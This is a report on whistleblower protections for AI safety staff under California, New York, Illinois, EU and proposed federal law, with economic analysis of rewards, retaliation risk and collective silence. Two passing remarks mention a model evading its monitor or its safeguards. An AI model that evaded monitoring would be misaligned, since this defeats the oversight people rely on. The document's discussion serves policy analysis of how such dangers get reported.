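Under SB 53, the employee first has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. LawAI notes that the burden of proof shifts similarly when employees sue under the older statute after reporting a legal violation.

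Suppose the evidence suggests a 60 per cent chance that a researcher's report contributed to their dismissal, and a 65 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed them anyway for using Signal. If the researcher had to prove that they would still have the job without the report, they would lose, because the chance of that is only 35 per cent. Under SB 53, they only have to show that the report probably contributed, and 60 per cent is enough. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts put no number on that standard, but if a judge treats it as about 75 per cent, the company's 65 per cent is too low and the researcher wins.

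A company might raise its 65 per cent to 85 and win if it had a written ban on Signal and had enforced it against other staff. Fixed rules and written reasons therefore help a company meet its burden of proof, and they would also reassure colleagues.

The employee can also ask for an order restraining the company while the case continues, but must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be worth more than damages to someone whose loss is mostly unvested shares, because an employee who is reinstated immediately would normally keep vesting. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

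California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. If a company dismisses an employee with $2.5 million in unvested shares, it recovers equity worth 250 times the maximum fine. LawAI expects the threat of a lawsuit to deter retaliation more than the fine does.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not protect whistleblowers. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the whole section. The text on the New York State Senate website contains no replacement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

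Even so, safety researchers in New York are better protected than most of their Californian colleagues, because the state's general statute is unusually broad. Section 740 of the Labor Law, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports about any activity that the worker reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no threshold of 50 casualties. The protection applies whether or not reporting is part of the worker's duties, which safety staff need because their job is to find dangers.

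New York protects a worker who reports to a public body only if the worker first makes a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and gives the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. This requirement does not apply if there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, if a warning would probably lead the company to hide evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act. An evaluator whose manager ordered the shortened test could rely on the last exception.

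Workers in New York have two years to sue for retaliation and can ask for a jury trial. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, punitive damages for wilful retaliation and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Under Section 740, the employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and it doesn't have to prove them by clear and convincing evidence. A worker who brings a baseless case may have to pay the company's legal fees.

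Illinois copied most of California's provisions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk, and requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. Staff may report to the state's emergency management agency as well as the Attorney General.

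But the Illinois act omits California's rules on proof, injunctions and legal fees, and bars private lawsuits for violations of the act itself. An employee would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already protects good-faith reports to officials or managers about a substantial and specific danger. SB 315 adds a sentence to that statute protecting anyone who discloses a violation of the frontier law in good faith. METR (2026) notes that the sentence does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

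### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. It covers workers, contractors, former staff and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. California's protections don't cover relatives, which LawAI thinks could strongly discourage potential whistleblowers in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

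People may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The directive also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Once a worker shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds for the action that caused the harm. National law sets the remedies, so they vary by country.

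The directive concerns breaches of law, and the EU's AI Act makes a dangerous release more likely to be a breach. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks, which the Act's Code of Practice groups as weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, has had the power to enforce these duties. It also has an online tool for whistleblowers. Meta declined to sign the Code, but METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. The Code commits them not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities and to tell workers every year about their whistleblower policies.

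Only employees whose contracts fall under EU law can enforce the directive's protection. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but if the company found out and dismissed them, Californian law might not help. Section 1102.5 protects reports about breaches of federal, state or local law, and SB 53 lists only Californian and federal authorities. If the facts fit one of the two statutes, the researcher would be better protected reporting them to the state's Attorney General.

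Many Google DeepMind researchers work in London, outside the EU. British employment law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger does not have to be unlawful.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with members of both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors in any industry that develops or uses AI. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over the worker or the problem. Including Congress is useful because LawAI doubts that it counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

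The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The second is a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The worker needs only a reasonable belief, so they would still be protected if they made an honest and sensible mistake.

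The second part of the definition concerns the company's response as well as the danger. Suppose a company knows a model can help with a biological weapon and adds a filter it considers adequate. A researcher who disagrees would need to reasonably believe that the filter was not an appropriate response. Reporting only the model's abilities might not be enough.

The bill would ban threats, blacklisting and harassment as well as dismissal, and would still apply after employment ends. A worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under an aviation whistleblower law's procedures and burdens of proof, which resemble SB 53's. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a jury in federal court. Contracts could not waive these rights, and a company could not force the worker into arbitration, which is private and usually keeps the evidence out of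 public view. This would limit the effect of confidentiality agreements on reports of AI dangers, much as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations.

| Law | Workers covered | Concerns they may report | Who may receive the report | Employer's burden once a link is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Breach of SB 53, catastrophic danger | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Clear and convincing evidence |
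| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breach of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Clear and convincing evidence |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former staff, individual contractors | Breach of law, substantial danger | Managers, public bodies | Other grounds for its action |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breach of law, substantial danger | Government agencies, managers, board members | Not set by the frontier law |
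| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, some relatives | Breach of EU law in listed fields | Company channel, authorities, sometimes the public | Justified grounds |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breach of federal law, poor response to a serious danger, security lapses | Managers, agencies, Congress | Clear and convincing evidence |

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass in some form. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also praised, with more reservations, the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a much wider bipartisan draft. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that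 a single objection can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Proposals to widen the bill

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to widen these proposals before passing any of them. They argue that financial whistleblower law has always lagged behind the tactics companies use. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis, and the SEC only later adopted rules targeting the contracts that companies used to buy silence. In AI, lawmakers can already see how companies discourage reports, and Congress could fill the remaining gaps with tools from other federal whistleblower laws. The three authors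 credit the defence amendment with adding contractors, although Grassley's original text already included them.

The bill's remedies have a weakness, given how frontier developers pay their staff. A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay "otherwise owed", and compensation for other losses and legal costs, but the text does not mention shares. Suppose an employee with a $400,000 salary is dismissed after month 18 of the hypothetical $4 million grant, finds no other work, and has their case decided 18 months later. By then they have missed $600,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares that would have vested. They return to the job with the last $1 million of the grant restored if they win, or forfeit all $2.5 million that was unvested at dismissal if they lose.

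The next table shows how much the treatment of those shares matters for an employee who has an even chance of winning and expects a $250,000 benefit from speaking up. It leaves out interest and legal fees.

| Treatment of the missed shares | Award if the employee wins | Expected loss from retaliation | Employee speaks if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal remedy at all | None | $3.1 million | 8 per cent |
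| Court ignores them | $1.2 million | $2 million | 12.5 per cent |
| Court compensates them once | $2.7 million | $1.25 million | 20 per cent |
| Court counts them as back pay and doubles them | $4.2 million | $0.5 million | 50 per cent |

Defining back pay to include unvested equity would therefore help this employee more than almost any other change to the bill. It would also lower q by giving the company a stronger reason not to retaliate. Without that definition, a court might still award the shares as compensation, but the employee cannot count on it when deciding whether to speak up.

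The bill also protects only a "lawful act". A company could argue that an employee broke the law by copying documents or opening a mailbox without permission to gather evidence. Safety staff with wide access to internal systems would be especially exposed to that argument. The bill leaves the courts to decide whether such conduct is lawful.

### A lawful release, reported four ways

Suppose a safety researcher believes a planned release is dangerous because four days of biological testing were too few to tell whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The company has followed its framework, which lets managers decide how long to test, and its public statements are accurate. The table shows how each choice the researcher could make would be protected in three states and under the federal bill.

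| The researcher tells | California | New York | Illinois, from January 2027 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Yes, if a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company's response seems inadequate |
| A state agency | Only the Attorney General, on the same conditions | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | Yes | Yes, if it is a regulatory or law enforcement agency |
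| A journalist | No | No | No | No |
| An outside assessor | No | No | Possibly | Arguable |

**A manager.** The researcher is probably a covered employee in California, and a pathogen could easily kill more than 50 people. They must be able to defend a reasonable belief that releasing the model poses a specific danger. "We tested too little to know" is weaker support for that belief than "in those four days it answered six questions it should have refused". In New York, a smaller danger would be enough.

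The researcher should tell the manager in writing, because a dated email makes it harder for the company to deny that it knew of the concern before the dismissal. The email also satisfies New York's requirement to tell a supervisor first.

In California, the researcher should report the danger to the Attorney General, whose hotline takes such reports, rather than to the Office of Emergency Services. That office receives developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not include it among the bodies to which a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 would protect a report to that office about a breach of law, but there is no breach in this case. The confidentiality agreement cannot stop the researcher from going to the Attorney General, because SB 53 forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents such a report.

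State officials may not be able to do much with the report. LawAI says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act without a legal violation, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, and SB 53 exempts the report from public records requests. If an official asked the company to explain its four-day test, the company might change its mind, but the official could not order it to test for longer.

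None of the American laws in the table would protect the researcher for going to a journalist. Even the new sentence in the Illinois law covers only disclosures of violations, and this release is lawful. The company could dismiss the researcher, and could also sue under the confidentiality agreement if the article revealed test results. Public disclosure may do more to stop a release than a confidential report, so the law protects the researcher least where d may be highest.

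In California, a researcher who reports to an outside assessor such as METR would depend on the company's own permission, because METR is not a government agency and its staff are not covered employees of the developer. Anthropic, for example, has a policy that staff may share most information with METR. If an employer broke such a promise by dismissing the researcher, the dismissal would not automatically be unlawful.

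Illinois may offer more protection, because its Whistleblower Act covers a disclosure to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about it. A senior METR researcher working under contract might count as such a supervisor. Under the federal bill, an employee could argue that an assessor hired by the company is an individual "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, though a court might disagree. LawAI adds that California does not protect assessors from retaliation, so a developer could stop working with one it considered too sympathetic to employees who raise concerns.

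Because protection depends so much on who receives a report and how it is worded, METR recommends talking to a lawyer before making one, and lists organisations that can help. One of them, LASST, runs a legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers, which lowers c. If V is $5 million and legal advice costs $20,000, even an employee who faces no risk of retaliation should speak only if doing so raises the chance of a fix by more than 0.4 percentage points. A warning to an official with no power over the release may not raise it that much.

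### Objections from employers and advocates

Employers worry most about secrets. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified for protection, the number who might use it unfairly would become very high. The laws partly address these concerns by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the press or rivals. Californian officials must also weigh the risk to trade secrets and security before passing a report on. But a state office that receives details of how a model evades its safeguards becomes a target for anyone who wants them, and California does not require its hotline to be nearly as secure as a developer's systems. Officials may need the test results but seldom the prompts.

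An employer may also fear that a poor performer who expects to be dismissed will file a safety report to gain legal protection. This fear is reasonable because even a sound decision may be hard to justify by clear and convincing evidence. However, a company that recorded its concerns about the employee's work before the report should usually win, and the suspicious timing would count against the employee. Courts can also discourage such claims under Section 740 by awarding legal fees against workers whose cases have no basis, whereas SB 53 provides for fees only when the employee wins.

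Advocates object that California's SB 53 protects the wrong people. The expert panel whose report preceded the law recommended covering contractors and third parties, and frontier developers use contractors to attack and test their models. Wiener defends SB 53 as new in protecting warnings about lawful practices, and Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a broader bill in 2024. New York's section 740 weakens the case for this compromise, because it has protected individual contractors and warnings about lawful dangers in every industry, and companies have not treated it as a reason to leave the state.

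Companies' complaints about having to follow different rules in each state could also lead to a federal law that removes some of the protection. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal law that overrode only AI-specific statutes might leave section 1102.5 and section 740 in place, because they apply to every employer. But a company that broke its own safety framework would no longer be breaching state law, so section 1102.5 would protect a Californian employee who reported this only if some other law required the company to follow the framework. Grassley's bill contains no clause that overrides state law.

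From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the warnings received from covered employees. These reports may show whether employees use the new protections. Few warnings could mean that companies resolve concerns themselves, that employees do not trust the hotline, or that the threshold of 50 casualties deters them from reporting.

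## What rewards and protections have done in other industries

Laws protecting AI employees are too new to show whether protection brings more or better warnings. There is much more evidence on fraud. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and the act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. In the decision rule, such an award raises R. European countries have mostly preferred protection to payment. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, conclude from the economic literature that rewards give people a stronger incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects.

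### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets above $750 million between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, discarded the weak ones and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they named the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the company's whistleblower.

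Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, about 17 per cent of those that the company had not revealed itself. Auditors exposed 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent, although finding fraud is part of their job. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work with almost no extra effort, as does an evaluator who watches a model evade its monitor.

Ten of the 27 employees hid their identity. Of the 17 who were named, 14 said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their responsibilities. These people had chosen to come forward, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse.

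Legal protection did not clearly help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud, yet the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 per cent afterwards. The numbers are small, and the sample covers only about two years under the new law. But the explanations that Dyck and colleagues suggest would also apply to AI companies. A law that protects a whistleblower's job does little about hostile colleagues or missed promotions, and it can't preserve the job if the company collapses.

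The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period. New rules had banned audit firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited and had given independent directors the power to hire the auditors, but other reforms came at the same time, so nobody can say which one worked. Before the reforms, an auditor who exposed a client's fraud was more likely to lose the client than one who stayed silent. Third-party assessors of AI models face a similar risk if a developer can withdraw their access, so making that access harder to withdraw might produce more warnings than another statute for employees.

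### What awards change

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for regulation and the number of management layers between staff and executives. The government pays many healthcare bills, so whistleblowers in that industry can often use the False Claims Act, which gives successful claimants 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The three claimants in the sample whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting between five and ten years.

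Healthcare may differ from other industries in ways that statistical controls can't capture. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012, when three appeals-court decisions made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country but not in others. Comparing courts bound by these decisions with the rest shows what happens when the award changes but the industry stays the same.

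The affected courts received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5 per cent longer, which suggests that the allegations were worth investigating, and the share of cases settled rose by 3 per cent. Awards may also deter fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports Heemin Lee's finding that state laws with rewards cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent, and that the SEC's programme had a similar effect.

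Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers through public records and compared each with a colleague of the same sex, similar age and similar position. Only 21 per cent of the whistleblowers reported no retaliation, and more than a third said that the company had fired them. Yet their income over the following decade was only 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower than their colleagues', or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Their expected reward of about $140,000 would cover more than 20 years of such losses.

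The income figures are based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, so someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The researchers also found career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, of whom 52 per cent had moved to a job at least as good as the old one. About eight years after the lawsuit, 42 per cent of the group were working in a different industry.

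Changing industry would be a bigger loss for a safety researcher, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. A reward of $140,000 is about three years' pay for an ordinary employee but about four months' salary for a researcher earning $400,000. It would also replace less than 6 per cent of $2.5 million in unvested shares.

### How the SEC pays

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC its own award programme. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects, and several whistleblowers may share it.

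Suppose a company pays a $12 million penalty. The award must be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Because this maximum is below $5 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get all of it, unless they took part in the fraud, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's own reporting system. If the penalty were $40 million, the maximum would be $12 million, and the SEC would choose a percentage based on how useful the whistleblower's information and help had been. If the company went bankrupt and paid only $2 million of the $12 million penalty, the award would be at most $600,000.

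In the 2025 fiscal year the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused 275. One whistleblower explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses but received nothing because the SEC had collected no money. In 2026 it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). But it ordered companies and individuals to pay only $1.095 billion that year, the lowest total since at least 2018. Awards depend on earlier penalties, so less money may be available for future whistleblowers.

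### False reports and bypassed managers

Critics fear that awards attract false or opportunistic claims. To check this, Dyck and colleagues counted the lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and found them less common in healthcare, where awards were available, than elsewhere. Dey and colleagues were more worried in a 2019 draft, because only 30 per cent of the False Claims Act cases had settled. In the 2021 version, they found that larger awards raised this share. That is better evidence about the effect of money than the 30 per cent figure, because a case can fail to settle for many reasons.

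Protection can also attract false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg with 648 participants, nearly all students. Each group of four had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain by breaking a rule at the bystander's expense, the employee could report the employer, and the prosecutor decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Half of the employees were less productive than a replacement, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported.

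The researchers compared a game without protection with one in which an employee who made any report could not be dismissed. In another version, the employee was protected only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct.

| Result | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
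| Productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protection made employees much more willing to report real misconduct, but prosecutors trusted their reports less. Without protection, averaged over the two kinds of employee, employees reported 70 per cent of misconduct and prosecutors investigated 93 per cent of reports, so about 65 per cent of misconduct was both reported and investigated. With protection for any report, employees reported 93 per cent of misconduct but prosecutors investigated only 65 per cent of reports, so the combined share fell to about 60 per cent. Prosecutors also investigated some cases that nobody had reported. Overall, the share of misconduct that escaped detection rose from 29 to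 38 per cent. Employers broke the rule at least as often with protection as without it.

False reports explain only part of the prosecutors' caution. When employees were protected only if their reports were confirmed, their reports were more accurate than with no protection, but prosecutors investigated fewer of them. The prosecutors may have assumed that protected employees lie more often than they do.

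California law and Grassley's federal bill protect anyone with a reasonable belief, which is closest to the middle version of the game. The experiment probably exaggerates how many employees would make a false report, since they have more to lose from one than the students did, including the respect of colleagues and the chance of another job. Its result about officials is harder to dismiss, because an official who receives a warning about a model's behaviour may lack the expertise to judge it and may start to ignore such warnings after a few false alarms, which would lower d for everyone. Protecting only confirmed reports would be a poor solution, since researchers would have to risk their jobs on whether an understaffed agency chose to investigate.

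Even an experienced agency can receive many useless reports. The SEC attributes about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in 2025 to two people. The number of tips is therefore a poor measure of whether awards work. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives roughly 24,000 tips for 2024 and 26,000 for 2026, but the same two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025.

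Employers also object that large awards tempt staff to go straight to the government instead of to managers who could fix the problem sooner. The 2019 draft found that only half of the whistleblowers had told their employer first. But Dey and colleagues found no fall in that share after awards grew, so larger awards do not seem to have discouraged internal reporting. Their data cannot show how many concerns companies resolved without a lawsuit. The SEC encourages internal reporting by paying more to people who used their company's own system, and a programme for AI staff could do the same.

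### Money and moral motives

Many safety researchers would say they speak up because it is right. Payment can weaken this kind of motive, an effect economists call crowding out. The company can also dismiss a warning as greed more easily when the researcher earns a million dollars from it. Much of the force of Jacob Coxon's resignation came from the shares he gave up.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested rewards and public opinion together. They recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and put some of them into firms of one manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings. This also benefited the employees but took money from six members of the public. Each employee had to decide in advance whether to report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50, and in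 half of the treatments it also earned a $5 reward.

The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money, and whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| Did the public know it had been harmed? | Could it send a judgement? | No reward | Reward |
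|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards increased reporting at least roughly threefold in three of the four settings. They had no effect in the fourth, where the public knew about the harm but could not respond. Butler and colleagues suspect some crowding out there but say they can only speculate. Each cell had 20 to 34 employees, so the exception could also be partly chance. Managers broke the law less often when employees could earn rewards, but too few managers broke it in any setting for the difference to be statistically significant.

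The experiment suggests that money and approval can reinforce each other when people understand what the whistleblower has saved them from. People outside an AI developer cannot see a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so a safety researcher's situation is usually closer to the top half of the table, where the chance of public judgement made employees less willing to report. The students in the experiment are a weak guide to safety researchers, though, because they risked $2.50 rather than millions and had not chosen their job out of concern about the harm.

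Other experiments disagree about whether rewards crowd out moral motives. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* found that rewards discouraged reporting in some contexts. Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested "prosocial rewards", which leave the whistleblower personally worse off than cash would. These rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and were no less motivating than cash. A payment to a charity of the employee's choice might therefore suit the many Anthropic staff who already plan to give their shares away. It would also make it harder to accuse the researcher of greed, though a company could still point out that the researcher had chosen who would benefit.

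### Dangers that bring no fine

Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty works for fraud because a successful case produces money. If an evaluator warns that four days of biological testing were too few, but the company has broken no law, there is no penalty to share, so R is zero however serious the danger. There is still no penalty if the warning persuades the company to test for longer and nobody is hurt. These awards reward people for exposing harm that has already happened, whereas the main purpose of a safety warning is to prevent it.

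Even when an AI company breaks the law, the fine may be too small to fund a large enough award. The hypothetical employee with $2.5 million in unvested shares, a 30 per cent chance of retaliation and a $250,000 expected benefit from speaking needs an expected reward above $500,000. If a tip has a one in five chance of earning an award, the award must exceed $2.5 million. If the award is 30 per cent of the money collected, the authorities must collect more than $8.3 million. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the employee's expected reward would be $60,000.

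The SEC's programme could pay much more, perhaps millions, if the company has misled its investors about its testing. The SEC is bringing fewer cases but says it is still concentrating on disclosures about AI, the National Law Review reports. But the award would depend on how much the SEC made the company pay for misleading investors, not on how much the model could harm the public. The company would owe nothing if it had honestly disclosed the shortened test or had said nothing specific about its testing.

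### Bounties, defence funds and insurance

A fixed bounty would not depend on a fine. A government or charity would promise a set sum for a certain kind of verified information, such as evidence that a developer had released a model after it failed a safety test. The SEC pays its awards from a common fund, which is filled by penalties and held about $318 million at the end of September 2025. An AI agency could run a similar fund and use fines from some cases to reward warnings that led to none.

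The chance of receiving the bounty matters as much as its size. The employee who needs an expected reward of $500,000 would need a bounty of $2.5 million if that chance were one in five, but only $625,000 if it were four in five. Clear conditions and quick decisions could therefore save the fund a lot of money. A fixed sum also removes an incentive to wait, because a whistleblower paid a percentage might earn more by letting a fraud grow. The SEC cut eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay.

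The difficulty is deciding what to verify. A panel can establish that a company cut a test short, but experts may disagree for years about whether the release was dangerous. A bounty for reporting that a company broke its own promises would be easier to administer, but it might lead companies to promise less. A charity that paid for confidential test results could expose itself and its sources to lawsuits. It could instead pay for reports made to officials, but it would then depend on the officials to confirm what they had received.

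Legal defence funds such as LASST's make the most difference when retaliation is unlikely. If the employee with $2.5 million in unvested shares faces a 5 per cent risk of dismissal, the expected loss is $125,000, well below the $250,000 benefit. An expected legal bill of $150,000 would bring the total to $275,000, enough to keep them quiet unless a fund paid the bill. At a 30 per cent risk, the expected loss of shares would be $750,000, and they would stay quiet even if a fund paid the legal bill.

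Income insurance would address that larger loss by paying whistleblowers who lost their jobs. An employee who bought it just before speaking out would gain little, because an insurer that knew the risk of job loss was 30 per cent would charge at least $300,000 for $1 million of cover. A premium equal to the expected payout would leave the decision rule unchanged, though a cautious person might still prefer a certain loss to a gamble. Employees would therefore have to join before they knew whether they would need the insurance. If 1,000 employees joined, five of them spoke out each year and 30 per cent of those lost their jobs, the scheme would pay out an average of $1.5 million a year, or $1,500 per member.

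A donor could pay the premiums, which would also avoid the problem that worried employees are the most likely to join. Someone would still have to decide which dismissals qualify for a payment. If the insurer required proof of retaliation, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might wait years to be paid, since the company denies retaliating. If it paid anyone who lost their job within a year of raising a concern, employees who expected a bad appraisal would have a reason to raise a concern, much like the unproductive employees in the Hamburg experiment.

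## Why employees who share a concern may not act together

The decision rule describes an employee acting alone, but d and q both depend on what colleagues do. Managers may listen to forty employees even if they would ignore one, and a company would struggle to dismiss two hundred critics at once. Members of a safety team who share a concern would therefore often do better to raise it together. Social scientists have several explanations for why people in this position stay quiet anyway, and these call for different remedies.

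### Free riding

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not usually act on a common interest, even if they all agree about it, because success would be a public good, a benefit that cannot feasibly be withheld from people who did not help to provide it. He compared such groups to firms in a competitive market, which would all like a higher price but each prefer that the others cut their output. A safer AI industry is also a public good, since an engineer who kept quiet benefits from it as much as a colleague who lost a job for speaking up.

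Suppose 50 safety researchers each value the delay of a risky release at $1 million. Protesting costs each participant $30,000 in expected retaliation and adds one percentage point to the chance of a delay. If all 50 protest, each has an expected gain of $500,000 at a cost of $30,000. But anyone who stays out gives up only $10,000 of that gain and saves $30,000. If they all reason this way, nobody protests.

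If the team had five members and each added ten points, protesting would be worth $100,000 to each member, and all five would join in. Olson gave three reasons why large groups do worse: each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to find it worthwhile to provide the benefit for everyone, and large groups are harder to organise. The shrinking share matters less for safety, because one person's safety takes nothing away from another's. Whether one extra protester makes a noticeable difference matters more. A lead evaluator whose approval is required for a release makes a noticeable difference at a company of any size.

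Olson thought that large groups need selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual contributes. Parson, Zeckhauser and Coglianese (2002), in *Collective Silence and Individual Voice*, recall his example of the American Medical Association, whose members paid for its lobbying through dues that also bought them professional status and referrals. In the 50-person team, free legal cover worth $25,000 to each participant would be enough, since $10,000 plus $25,000 exceeds $30,000. Colleagues' contempt for people who stay out could work the same way. But the company also has selective incentives, including promotions and unvested shares, and it can usually offer or withdraw far more than the organisers can.

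Olson's argument assumes self-interest. He noted that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even with the help of patriotism, but he also said his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic groups. Safety teams fall somewhere between the self-interested and the philanthropic. A researcher who cares as much about the other 49 as about themselves would value one percentage point at $500,000 and join the protest. But people who want the problem fixed for everyone's sake may still hope that somebody else will report it.

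### When one report is enough

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses situations in which one person can provide what the whole group wants. Suppose several evaluators know that a team cut a test short, and a single report to a regulator would get the test repeated. Each evaluator gains b if anyone reports, and whoever reports loses c, which is less than b. A sole witness would therefore report, but when there are several, each would rather leave it to a colleague.

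If the evaluators cannot coordinate and are all alike, the stable outcome is for each to keep quiet with the same probability, s. That probability must make reporting and silence equally attractive. Reporting yields b − c for certain. Silence yields b unless all the others are silent too, so with N evaluators its expected value is b × (1 − s^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives s^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore

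**P(nobody reports) = s^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))**

If a report is worth $250,000 to each evaluator and costs $50,000 to make, c/b is 0.2.

| Evaluators who know | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
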